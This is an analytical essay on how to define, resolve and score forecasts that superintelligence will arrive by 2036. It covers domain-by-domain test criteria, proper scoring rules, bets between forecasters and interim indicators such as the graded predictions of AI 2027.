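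These rules measure growth well, but growth is a poor measure of superintelligence. In October 2026 the Metaculus median for world growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, and the upper quartile was 11.6%. Only 35 people answered, but if they are right, the world could have AGI for five years without passing the 15% test. A superintelligence finished in October 2036 would have almost no time to affect that year's output. Conversely, a boom could come from huge numbers of cheap AI workers, none of them better than a top expert.

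The forecasts suggest that people don't have a firm view of such growth. In the post-tournament survey, superforecasters gave transformative AI, defined by the 15% threshold, a 3.8% chance by 2070. They gave the same growth a 3% chance by 2100, although allowing more time can't make an event less likely.

The economy of 2026 does not meet the growth test, which is correct because today's AI is not superintelligent. Tests based on scientific achievements are more likely to count it as superintelligent by mistake. Genewein and colleagues list several AI achievements of this kind: a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches.

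In December 2025, a Manifold user included an AI-assisted solution to a Millennium Prize problem in a list of events that might happen in 2026. It happened within a year, so requiring such a solution once sounded ambitious but is now too weak a test of superintelligence. Requiring discoveries in dozens of fields would make the test hard enough, but a real superintelligence might then fail it while waiting for laboratory results.

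### The verdict of a judge or panel

Judges can consider things that no formula covers, but the result depends on who they are. Forecasters in the XPT estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. In the later survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation, superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. They evidently expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard. Bostrom, born in 1973, would be 127 in 2100, so a question that runs that long also needs a rule for replacing its judge.

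Metaculus can resolve its general AI question based on a "confident credible statement" from a developer that an existing system meets the criteria, which lets the developer judge its own work. It can also resolve the question by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI would be "verified by an independent expert panel". Confirmation by the panel would have ended the companies' revenue-sharing agreement, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. The announcement named no panel members and didn't define AGI. Because the panel's job was to check declarations,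 it might never have considered a superintelligence that OpenAI chose not to declare.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that OpenAI and Microsoft had changed their standard for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, the companies' 2023 agreement instead required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. A popular chatbot could pass that test without being very intelligent, and a superintelligence might fail it if it were never released.

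The panel no longer seems to matter. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of its technology's progress, and did not mention the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected AGI in 2050, so most members would presumably have voted no if asked about current systems in spring 2026. They answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, which might have changed a few votes.

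### Cases to settle in advance

A company could build a superintelligence and keep it secret, perhaps to use it for its own research. A Manifold question about the predictions in *AI 2027* excluded secret in-house models because nobody could grade them accurately. Metaculus's general AI question uses the date when someone first describes the system in public, so a system built in 2036 and revealed in 2037 would count for 2037. That rule is convenient, but it tests a different claim, because the ten-year forecast is about when the system exists. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which shows that outsiders can examine unreleased models if the company agrees.

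AI may also become superhuman in most fields but not all. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current models as strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poor in long-term memory and speed. "Virtually all" allows a few gaps like these, so the criteria should list the domains and specify how many the system may fail. If the criteria used an average score instead, a system that far exceeds humans in mathematics could pass even though it cannot negotiate.

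Genewein and colleagues consider large collectives of AI agents one of four possible routes to superintelligence, along with larger versions of AGI, new kinds of AI and self-improvement. Metaculus's general AI question rules out a collection of specialized programs, while its superintelligence question lets the AI design specialized systems. Counting combinations makes more sense for this forecast, because Bostrom's definition concerns how well a system performs, not how it was built. But the AI has to coordinate the parts itself, since if an engineer must choose the right program for each step, some of the intelligence belongs to the engineer.

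Any fixed exam will probably stop being useful long before 2036. Sarma and colleagues report that test questions have leaked into training data, and that AI often saturates leading benchmarks within two years of their release. For example, in October 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the top score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027. An exam also can't measure a large lead over people who already score near the maximum. If the best people score 95%, AI can beat them by at most five points.

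Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent new questions, private test sets and evaluators outside the AI companies. Direct comparisons of an AI's work with an expert's also help, since they have no maximum score. Judges may struggle to choose between two answers they barely understand, so the tasks need outcomes that judges can check, such as whether a forecast comes true or a design works.

People will also argue about whether someone has changed the standard. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* led to a dispute over how strictly to read a clause about timing. One trader worried that a forecaster might claim to have been right "in spirit" while admitting to being wrong by the letter. Written criteria can't prevent such claims, but they can include a rule that the forecast will be judged by their exact wording. Whoever writes the criteria should publish a dated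 copy, and anyone who later prefers different wording should start a new question.

A catastrophe could leave nobody to check the forecast. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo describes a bet that avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. Grilo paid €10,000 at the start and is due €20,000 if humanity survives to the end of 2027.

Only people alive after the deadline can grade the forecast, so the record will be biased. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline, and half of those cases would leave no one alive. People survive in 80% of all cases, including the 20% in which superintelligence arrives without killing everyone. Survivors would see superintelligence only a quarter of the time, so the 40% forecast would look too high. A catastrophe that people survive would not prove the forecast right,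 since a much weaker AI could help someone cause one.

A deliberate pause should void a forecast only if the forecast was conditional on no pause. An unconditional forecast must already include the chance of one. Lifland and colleagues exclude a "substantial deliberate slowdown" without saying how long or how wide it must be. The Manifold list is more precise. It defines a pause as an agreement between frontier companies not to advance capabilities for at least a month, and a month without new models doesn't count.

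A one-month pause is too short to justify voiding a ten-year forecast, though, because it would barely change the probability. In the made-up distribution used earlier, even a full year without progress lowers the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2036 only from 46% to 44%.

### Model criteria for 31 December 2036

We use the following criteria to judge whether, by the end of 31 December 2036 (UTC), an AI system exists that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The system may combine any number of models and tools, but people may not help it after giving it a task. It doesn't need a robot body, and its cost doesn't matter.

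The test covers forty domains. Thirty are occupations drawn at random from the mostly non-physical ones in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and ten are fields of research. The UK AI Security Institute publishes the list in 2027 and runs the test each year from 2028. For each domain, it commissions twenty new tasks and keeps them private until the test is over. The AI and one of the world's leading experts in the domain each have up to a month to do each task. Judges compare the results without knowing which are the AI's.

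The AI passes a domain if it wins at least sixteen of the twenty comparisons. This pass mark comes from the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, in which the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Suppose the best experts beat the median professional three times out of four, or at odds of three to one. In rating systems like the one used in chess, doubling a lead squares the odds, so an AI that meets the definition should beat the best experts at odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time.

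The pass mark is at least sixteen wins out of twenty, a little lower than 90% to allow for bad luck. A system that would win 90% of comparisons in the long run passes about 96% of the time, while one that only equals the experts passes 0.6% of the time. The three-to-one figure is a guess, and the true odds will vary between domains.

| Grade | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True | A system that existed by the deadline passes at least 38 of the 40 domains | Results published by the UK AI Security Institute, or by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation if the institute can't run the test |
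| Partly met | The best such system passes 20 to 37 domains, or wins more than half the comparisons in at least 38 domains without qualifying as true | The same results |
| False | No system meets either condition, and no void clause applies | The same results, or the panel's verdict if a leading developer refuses the test |
| Void, in every version | A war or disaster stops frontier AI development for at least two years in total before any system qualifies as true | Epoch AI's records of new models and working data centers |
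| Void, only in the version that assumes no slowdown | Laws or agreements forbid more capable systems for at least twelve months in total, before any system qualifies as true, and cover most of the world's AI computing power | The published laws or agreements, and Epoch AI's estimates of computing power |

A "partly met" result should count as false when scoring the probability, because the forecast was about superintelligence. Recording that result separately still shows how close AI came to superintelligence.

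If a developer refuses the test, a panel of fifteen decides whether its system would probably have passed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a suitable pool, LEAP, which includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, draws the fifteen at random and excludes anyone who works for an AI developer or owns shares in one. A grade of true or partly met requires at least ten votes. The panel must also look for a hidden system if US real GDP per person rises 15% above its previous peak, measured by the official series and rules from the growth bet, but growth alone never decides the grade.

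The system must exist by the deadline, but evidence about it may arrive later. Each developer gives the institute a digital fingerprint of its best models every year and again at the deadline. Testers can't learn anything about a model from its fingerprint, but they can use it to confirm later that a stored copy has not changed. The institute publishes a provisional grade on 31 March 2037 and a final one on 31 December 2038. Between those dates it may test stored systems, without any training or tools added after the deadline. New evidence doesn't change the final grade. If someone proves in 2040 that a secret superintelligence existed in 2036, the official grade will be wrong, but without a cutoff, a grade of false would never be final.

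The test has weaknesses. It requires 800 tasks, which could take up to 67 years of expert work, and the best people may be too busy to take part. A month is also too short to show whether an AI can manage a ten-year project, so an AI could pass and still fall short of the superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. A system exactly at the 90% level in every domain would fail the test about one time in four by chance.

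The systems of December 2026 might pass in a few domains, such as pure mathematics and some kinds of programming. That would be far fewer than 38 and probably fewer than the 20 needed for "partly met".

### Three imagined outcomes

In one possible future, a company finishes a superintelligence in November 2036, registers its fingerprint and uses it only for internal research. The systems the institute has been able to test pass at most 17 domains, and the panel has no good evidence about the hidden one, so the provisional grade is false. In 2038 a new law forces the company to hand over a stored copy, which passes 39 domains, so the final grade is true. If the criteria had used the date of the first public description, as Metaculus does, the forecast would have been graded false.

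In another scenario, US output per person grows 17% in 2035. AI companies have replaced all their researchers, and newspapers announce the age of superintelligence. The best system passes 31 domains, but the top human experts still often win in teaching, negotiation and several experimental sciences. The grade is partly met, which is scored as false. This system would have passed the growth test and the staffing test for SAR.

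In the last case, the United States and China ban the development of more capable systems from 2029 to the end of 2031, and the agreement covers nearly all of the world's AI chips. By the deadline, the best system passes 14 domains. An unconditional forecast of superintelligence is false, and a forecast that assumed no deliberate slowdown is void. If a system had passed 38 domains in 2028, before the agreement began, both forecasts would have been true.

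## How much can one outcome say about a probability?

One outcome can be strong evidence against a forecast only if the forecaster had nearly ruled that outcome out. If someone gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, neither its arrival nor its absence would be surprising enough to show that the forecast was wrong. If they had given it a 0.1% chance and it arrived, they might have been unlucky, but it's much more likely that the forecast was bad.

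Some published forecasts are 0% or 100%, and a single outcome could prove such a forecast wrong. For example, the median researcher gave a 0% chance of full automation of labor within ten years, and Elon Musk gave a 100% chance of AI that exceeds all humans combined by 2030.

### Ruling out the very unlikely

Cournot's principle is the idea that people can treat a sufficiently improbable event as impossible. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces its history. In 1843, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but never happens. He thought that probability theory is informative about the real world only when it rules events out in this way.

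Supporters of the principle disagreed about how small the probability has to be. The naturalist Buffon set the limit at 1 in 10,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million for human affairs and far smaller numbers for the Earth and the universe. The earlier ten-year probabilities, which range from 5% to 74%, are far above all of these limits.

The principle applies only to events that someone singled out in advance. As Shafer pointed out in a 2026 article, improbable things happen all the time, since one ticket in a lottery will win. If superintelligence arrives, almost every forecaster will have given the day it arrives a chance of far less than 1%. That doesn't refute their forecasts, because nobody singled out that day in advance.

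The mathematician Maurice Fréchet distinguished a strong form of the principle, that a very improbable event will not happen on a particular trial, from a weak form, that such events happen rarely over many trials. The decade to 2036 will happen only once, so grading a single forecast of it requires the strong form. But the British logician John Venn called it a common mistake to assume that a very unlikely event won't happen at all.

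The philosopher Karl Popper ran into a related difficulty in the 1930s. He thought that observations must be able to contradict a scientific statement, but no finite number of coin tosses can contradict the statement that a coin is fair. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, and in a long enough series of tosses it should. Popper's answer was that scientists adopt a rule of rejecting a hypothesis when a result occurs that would be extremely improbable if the hypothesis were true. They have to choose how improbable the result must be, because the threshold doesn't follow from logic.

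A 30% forecast of superintelligence by 2036 gets only one trial, whereas people can toss a coin many times. The result can therefore only make people trust the forecaster somewhat more or somewhat less.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. The two best-known rules, written as penalties so that lower is better, are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

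Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the stated probability of the event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier proposed his rule in 1950 because he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

A simpler rule would fail that test. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the result, so that a 30% forecast receives a penalty of 0.3 if the event doesn't happen and 0.7 if it does. The table shows the average penalty that a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% should expect for stating different probabilities.

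| Stated probability | Distance | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

Under the distance rule, this forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by forecasting 0%. Under the other two rules, the forecaster minimizes it by reporting the 30% they actually believe, and statisticians call such rules proper. The Brier score works because squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately. Lowering the forecast from 30% to 0% reduces the penalty by 0.09 if nothing happens but raises it by 0.51 if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks has a 30% chance.

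The two proper rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by about 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus uses this score and restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% to avoid infinite penalties.

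Proper scoring rules reward honesty only on average, so an overconfident forecaster can easily beat a careful one on a single question. Metaculus warns users that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline, another gives it 20%, and it doesn't arrive. Their Brier scores are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04. The first penalty is sixteen times the second, but that doesn't make the 20% forecaster sixteen times as credible.

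The likelihood ratio is a better measure of how far trust should shift, where trust is the probability that a forecaster's view of the question is right, assuming that one of the two is. The 20% forecaster gave non-arrival an 80% chance and the 80% forecaster gave it 20%, so non-arrival favors the 20% forecaster by 4 to 1. Multiplying the earlier odds that the 20% forecaster is right by this ratio gives the new odds. An observer who trusted the two equally should now give the 20% forecaster an 80% chance of being right, and one who favored the 80% forecaster by 4 to 1 should now trust the two equally.

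The logarithmic score contains the same information. The penalties are 1.61 and 0.22, and the difference, 1.39, is the natural logarithm of 4.

Even if 80% is the correct probability of superintelligence within ten years, there is a one-in-five chance that it won't arrive by then. The forecaster who said 80% would then score worse than one who gave a lower probability, despite having made the better forecast.

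Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and we will know sooner whether one happened. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo gives it more than 50% and Erdil around 20%. The table rounds Kokotajlo's figure to 50%.

| Result | Kokotajlo's Brier score | Erdil's Brier score | Likelihood ratio | Equal trust becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens before 2029 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.5 to 1 for Kokotajlo | 71 to 29 for Kokotajlo |
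| It doesn't | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.6 to 1 for Erdil | 62 to 38 for Erdil |

Neither result would be strong evidence for one man's forecast over the other's. On average, it would take about fifteen independent questions with the same gap between their forecasts to reach odds of 20 to 1.

Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" is also harder to test than a precise number would be. If his real figure is 70%, the ratios become 3.5 to 1 if the predicted event happens and 2.7 to 1 if it doesn't. He made an exception for a substantial slowdown of the AI companies, which makes the forecast even harder to test.

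### Scoring a whole arrival distribution

A yes-or-no question about arrival by the end of 2036 leaves out most of the information in a probability distribution over arrival years. The two made-up forecasters from earlier, one with a peak in 2029 and the other with a steady 6% a year, both gave 46% by that date, so they get practically the same score whatever happens. Scoring their forecasts for the year of arrival can distinguish between them.

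| Result | Chance given by the forecaster with a 2029 peak | Chance given by the 6%-a-year forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 2029 | 8% | 5.3% | 1.5 to 1 for the 2029 peak |
| Arrives in 2036 | 2% | 3.4% | 1.7 to 1 for 6% a year |
| Has not arrived by the end of 2036 | 54% | 54% | 1 to 1 |

This is the logarithmic score applied to years. It gives no credit for a near miss, so if superintelligence arrives in 2029, a forecaster who was confident of 2030 scores as badly as one who was confident of 2035. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the Brier score added up over every possible deadline, does give credit for near misses. With a deadline at the end of each year through 2036 and arrival in 2029, the penalties total 3.50 for the forecaster with the 2029 peak and 3.74 for the other.

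People will want to grade these forecasts while superintelligence still hasn't arrived. Grading only the predictions of events that have already happened favors whoever predicts everything too early. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated product failures. Two imaginary forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other expected failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who expected early failures had the lower average penalty, 0.237 against 0.315. With a proper score that included the products still working at a six-month cutoff, the accurate forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.232 against 0.275.

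Anyone who judges AI forecasters only by milestones that AI has already reached makes the same mistake. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by cutting the forecast off at the same point as the observations and then scoring it as usual. Cut off at the end of 2030, the forecast with the 2029 peak becomes a probability for each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 76% chance of "later". If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, the logarithmic score uses the 76%, and the CRPS adds up only the deadlines that have passed. The other forecaster gave "later" 78%, so four years without superintelligence would favor that forecaster by only 1.03 to 1.

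A median date can be scored in a similar way. If 2036 ends without superintelligence, a median of 2030 is at least six years too early. Medians of 2039 and 2060 get the same score because both fall after 2036. Taggart and colleagues prove that no such method exists for a mean arrival date. The mean depends on how far the distribution extends past the cutoff, where nobody has observed anything yet.

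Scoring can also reward exaggerated forecasts when a question can resolve early. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. If the average score covered only the days before resolution, forecasters could gain by starting near 100%, in case of an early "yes", and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by including the days after an early resolution in the average, with a score of zero. A question about superintelligence by 2036 has the same structure, so it needs the same rule.

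A pause in AI development is harder to handle. When the cutoff is uncertain, Jonkers and colleagues assume that, after accounting for known differences between cases, its timing is unrelated to when the event would have happened. That assumption may not hold for a ban, because governments may be most likely to ban development when superintelligence looks close. If so, treating a ban as an ordinary cutoff, or voiding the forecast, would discard many of the cases in which forecasts of early arrival were about to come true.

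### Shared arguments and lucky guesses

Suppose a hundred people each give superintelligence an 80% chance because they all accept the same argument, that automated AI research will keep accelerating. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, that is one test of their shared argument, so the likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 counts once rather than a hundred times, and all hundred people lose credibility together.

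Agreement among a hundred forecasters before the outcome is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the errors in their forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all hundred is about as accurate as averaging two independent forecasts. Separate questions can be correlated too, and Metaculus usually adjusts the weight of a tournament question that is highly correlated with others.

A large group of forecasters will also include some lucky guessers. The 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers, so a few will probably turn out to have been almost exactly right about when high-level machine intelligence arrives. They deserve little extra trust for this unless someone had reason to pick them out before the result.

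A forecaster who was right for the wrong reason also deserves less trust. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance before 2029, made up of 45% through a software feedback loop and 5% through ordinary progress. Another gives it 20%, with 10% for each route. If superintelligence arrives, that fact alone favors the first forecaster by 2.5 to 1. But if it arrived through ordinary progress, taking the route into account favors the second by 2 to 1.

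The same goes for skeptics. Someone who expected AI to be hopeless at research deserves little credit if AI does most of the research and a treaty then stops the research. If forecasters write down a probability for each route, others can check their reasons as well as their dates.

### Bets as tests

Bets make people pay for being wrong, and they can also measure evidence. Shafer proposes testing a forecaster by placing imaginary bets at the forecaster's own odds. The more these bets multiply the money risked, the more they discredit the forecaster.

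For example, the 20% forecaster could bet a dollar against the 80% forecaster, putting 20 cents on arrival and 80 cents on non-arrival. At the 80% forecaster's odds, each dollar of payout on non-arrival costs 20 cents. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, the bet on arrival pays nothing and the 80 cents become $4, so the original dollar has grown fourfold, matching the likelihood ratio. Shafer adds that careful bets over many rounds are more persuasive than careless ones.

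In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 in August 2026 against $240,000 from Moll and Ho. At those odds, both sides break even on average if 15% growth has a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but we can't tell from the terms how far apart they are. If the growth happens, MacAskill's side will have multiplied its stake by 5, which is moderate evidence that 20% was too low. If it doesn't, Moll and Ho will have multiplied theirs by only 1.25, which is hardly any evidence that 20% was too high.

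Even the 20% is hard to interpret, because people would probably be richer in a boom and value extra money less. If a dollar would then be worth half as much to both sides, odds of 4 to 1 would be fair at a 33% chance of such growth.

Lost interest also distorts the odds. If Moll and Ho had to set aside their $240,000 without earning interest, winning $60,000 after more than seven years would be a return of about 3% a year. The problem is much worse at longer odds. A skeptic betting at 99 to 1 must set aside $99 to win $1, and over ten years that $99 could have earned about $48 in an account paying 4%. So a lack of takers at 99 to 1 is poor evidence that nobody believes the chance is below 1%.

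In a bet on catastrophe, the optimist pays first because the pessimist's winnings would be worthless if the catastrophe happened. Caplan (2017), an economist, paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a similar bet between Caplan and Greg Colbourn, for $250 up front and $500 later.

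If the timing of the payments didn't matter, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50% chance of doom. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If his only alternative were a bank loan at 7% above inflation, the bet would be a good deal even if he were sure the world would survive. If a bank offered him 3%, he would do better to borrow from the bank even if he were sure the world would end, since he wouldn't have to repay the bank either. So the terms people will accept depend on their borrowing rates as well as their beliefs.

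The bet between Grilo and Colbourn also doubles the money, but in less than four years, or about 20% a year above inflation. One participant in the discussion of the bet could borrow at about 10%, though only with cryptocurrency as collateral. A loan at that rate looks cheaper, but a bet can also be valuable as a signal, according to another comment. Another attraction is that Grilo paid the €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, which could use the money before any catastrophe.

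Unclear terms also distort the price. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky wins if AI's effects become dramatic enough by the end of 2044. One of the conditions is a fourfold rise in real global output, counted "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky gets $5,000 if it is plausible, "according to Bryan Caplan", that at least one condition was true, so one of the bettors is also the judge. If Karnofsky thought a condition had a 50% chance of being met, but saw a 20% risk that Caplan would then disagree that it had been, he should put his chance of winning at only 40%.

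A bet with more specific terms may be a poor test of the underlying disagreement. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets $5,000 against $25,000, which implies a 16.67% chance of a crash by the end of 2026. A crash counts if at least two of three criteria based on prominent AI companies are met, but the bettors admit that other events could affect such measures without a real crash. The bettor who doubted a crash has already asked for his $5,000. His win is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because AI progress could continue through a crash, or stall without one.

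The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerns an even-odds bet by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent. In a comment on the market, one bettor admitted that his timelines were too long, that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that he had missed that past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot. Losing such a bet counts against the choice of milestones as well as the belief in longer timelines.

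## What can be checked before the deadline?

We can learn something about a ten-year forecast before the end of 2036, because people who disagree about superintelligence also disagree about nearer events. They disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research in 2027, when it will manage work that is hard to grade, and whether economies will grow unusually fast before 2030. Over the past two years, AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. But many of the benchmark results that people cite as evidence favor neither side, because both sides expected them.

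### What makes an indicator useful

An interim indicator is an event or quantity that people can check before the deadline. It is useful only if people with rival views give it clearly different probabilities and it bears on whether superintelligence will arrive.

Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, another gives it 10%, and an observer who trusts them equally gives it 40%. Both forecasters also give a 90% chance that some model will break the record on a popular coding test next year. The observer should stay at 40% whether or not a model breaks the record, because the forecasters agreed on how likely that was.

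Suppose the two forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will soon be three times as fast as it used to be. The 70% forecaster gives this a 60% chance, and the 10% forecaster gives it a 10% chance. If it happens, the odds favor the 70% forecaster by 6 to 1, so the observer should give that forecaster 86% of the weight and the other 14%. The observer's new probability of superintelligence is then 0.86 × 70% plus 0.14 × 10%, or about 61%.

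| Indicator | 70% forecaster | 10% forecaster | Observer's probability if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New record on a coding test | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Progress three times as fast | 60% | 10% | 61% | 28% |

Benchmark results often don't favor either earlier or later forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Epoch AI graded a survey in which 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, predicted how AI would do in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On five benchmarks related to AI research, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

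People who agree about test scores can still disagree about what they mean, and a high score can't settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who predicted very different dates for human-level AI, largely because Erdil considered benchmarks a poor measure of progress toward it.

An indicator can also be surprising but nearly irrelevant. The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. They misjudged public opinion, which has little to do with what AI can do.

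To find out whether an indicator matters, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if tests of AI research ability gave particular results. If someone's prediction is the same whatever the result, the test isn't a useful indicator for that person. Eighteen people are too few to settle which tests matter, but anyone who proposes an indicator could first ask whether different results would change people's forecasts.

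The same evidence can also affect near and distant dates differently. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that such an early date seemed to require. The post also describes a reasonable case for raising the chance of reaching it by 2033, since the steady growth of time horizons made that trend easier to trust, but concludes that the disappointing evidence outweighed it. Within months, the next models beat expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two consecutive rounds of new coding models that were better than its author had predicted.

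### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and gave each result a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took about six months, reaching that valuation by October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

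Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged those, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred the categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what the models can do.

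The multiplier then gives new dates for the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the process would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

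A note from July 2026 raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put it at 70–90% in August. Progress had sped up, but part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The August update left out some older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, when SWE-bench had been far behind.

Forecasters who grade themselves have a reason to be generous, although these forecasters chose a headline figure of 65% when they could have defended 84%. Their judgment matters more for predictions without clear data. For example, they marked AI's contribution to software research as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that the data on this are very poor, noting that Anthropic's staff had reported speed-ups ranging from 30%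 to 700%. The forecasters agreed that they needed better estimates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to decide which curve counted as their prediction, because a graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve their model produced. Their verdicts on the predictions made in words were even less precise. They rated most of these as on pace, but one, that companies would write down rules for their models' behavior, was already true when they published it. Another, that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, was wrong by their own estimate, which put the lead at zero to two months.

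Even an impartial grade of 100% on the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* would not settle its main disagreement with slower forecasts. The forecasts differ mostly about what happens after AI takes over coding, and none of the 2025 predictions tested that.

Progress toward the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 is mixed. On one version of its path, models should now have an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. The best public models are far behind, with horizons of up to 27 hours at a success rate of only 50%. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, and the acceleration of AI research appears to be too.

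### The speed-up that surprised its forecasters

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November 2026 that AI was producing a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

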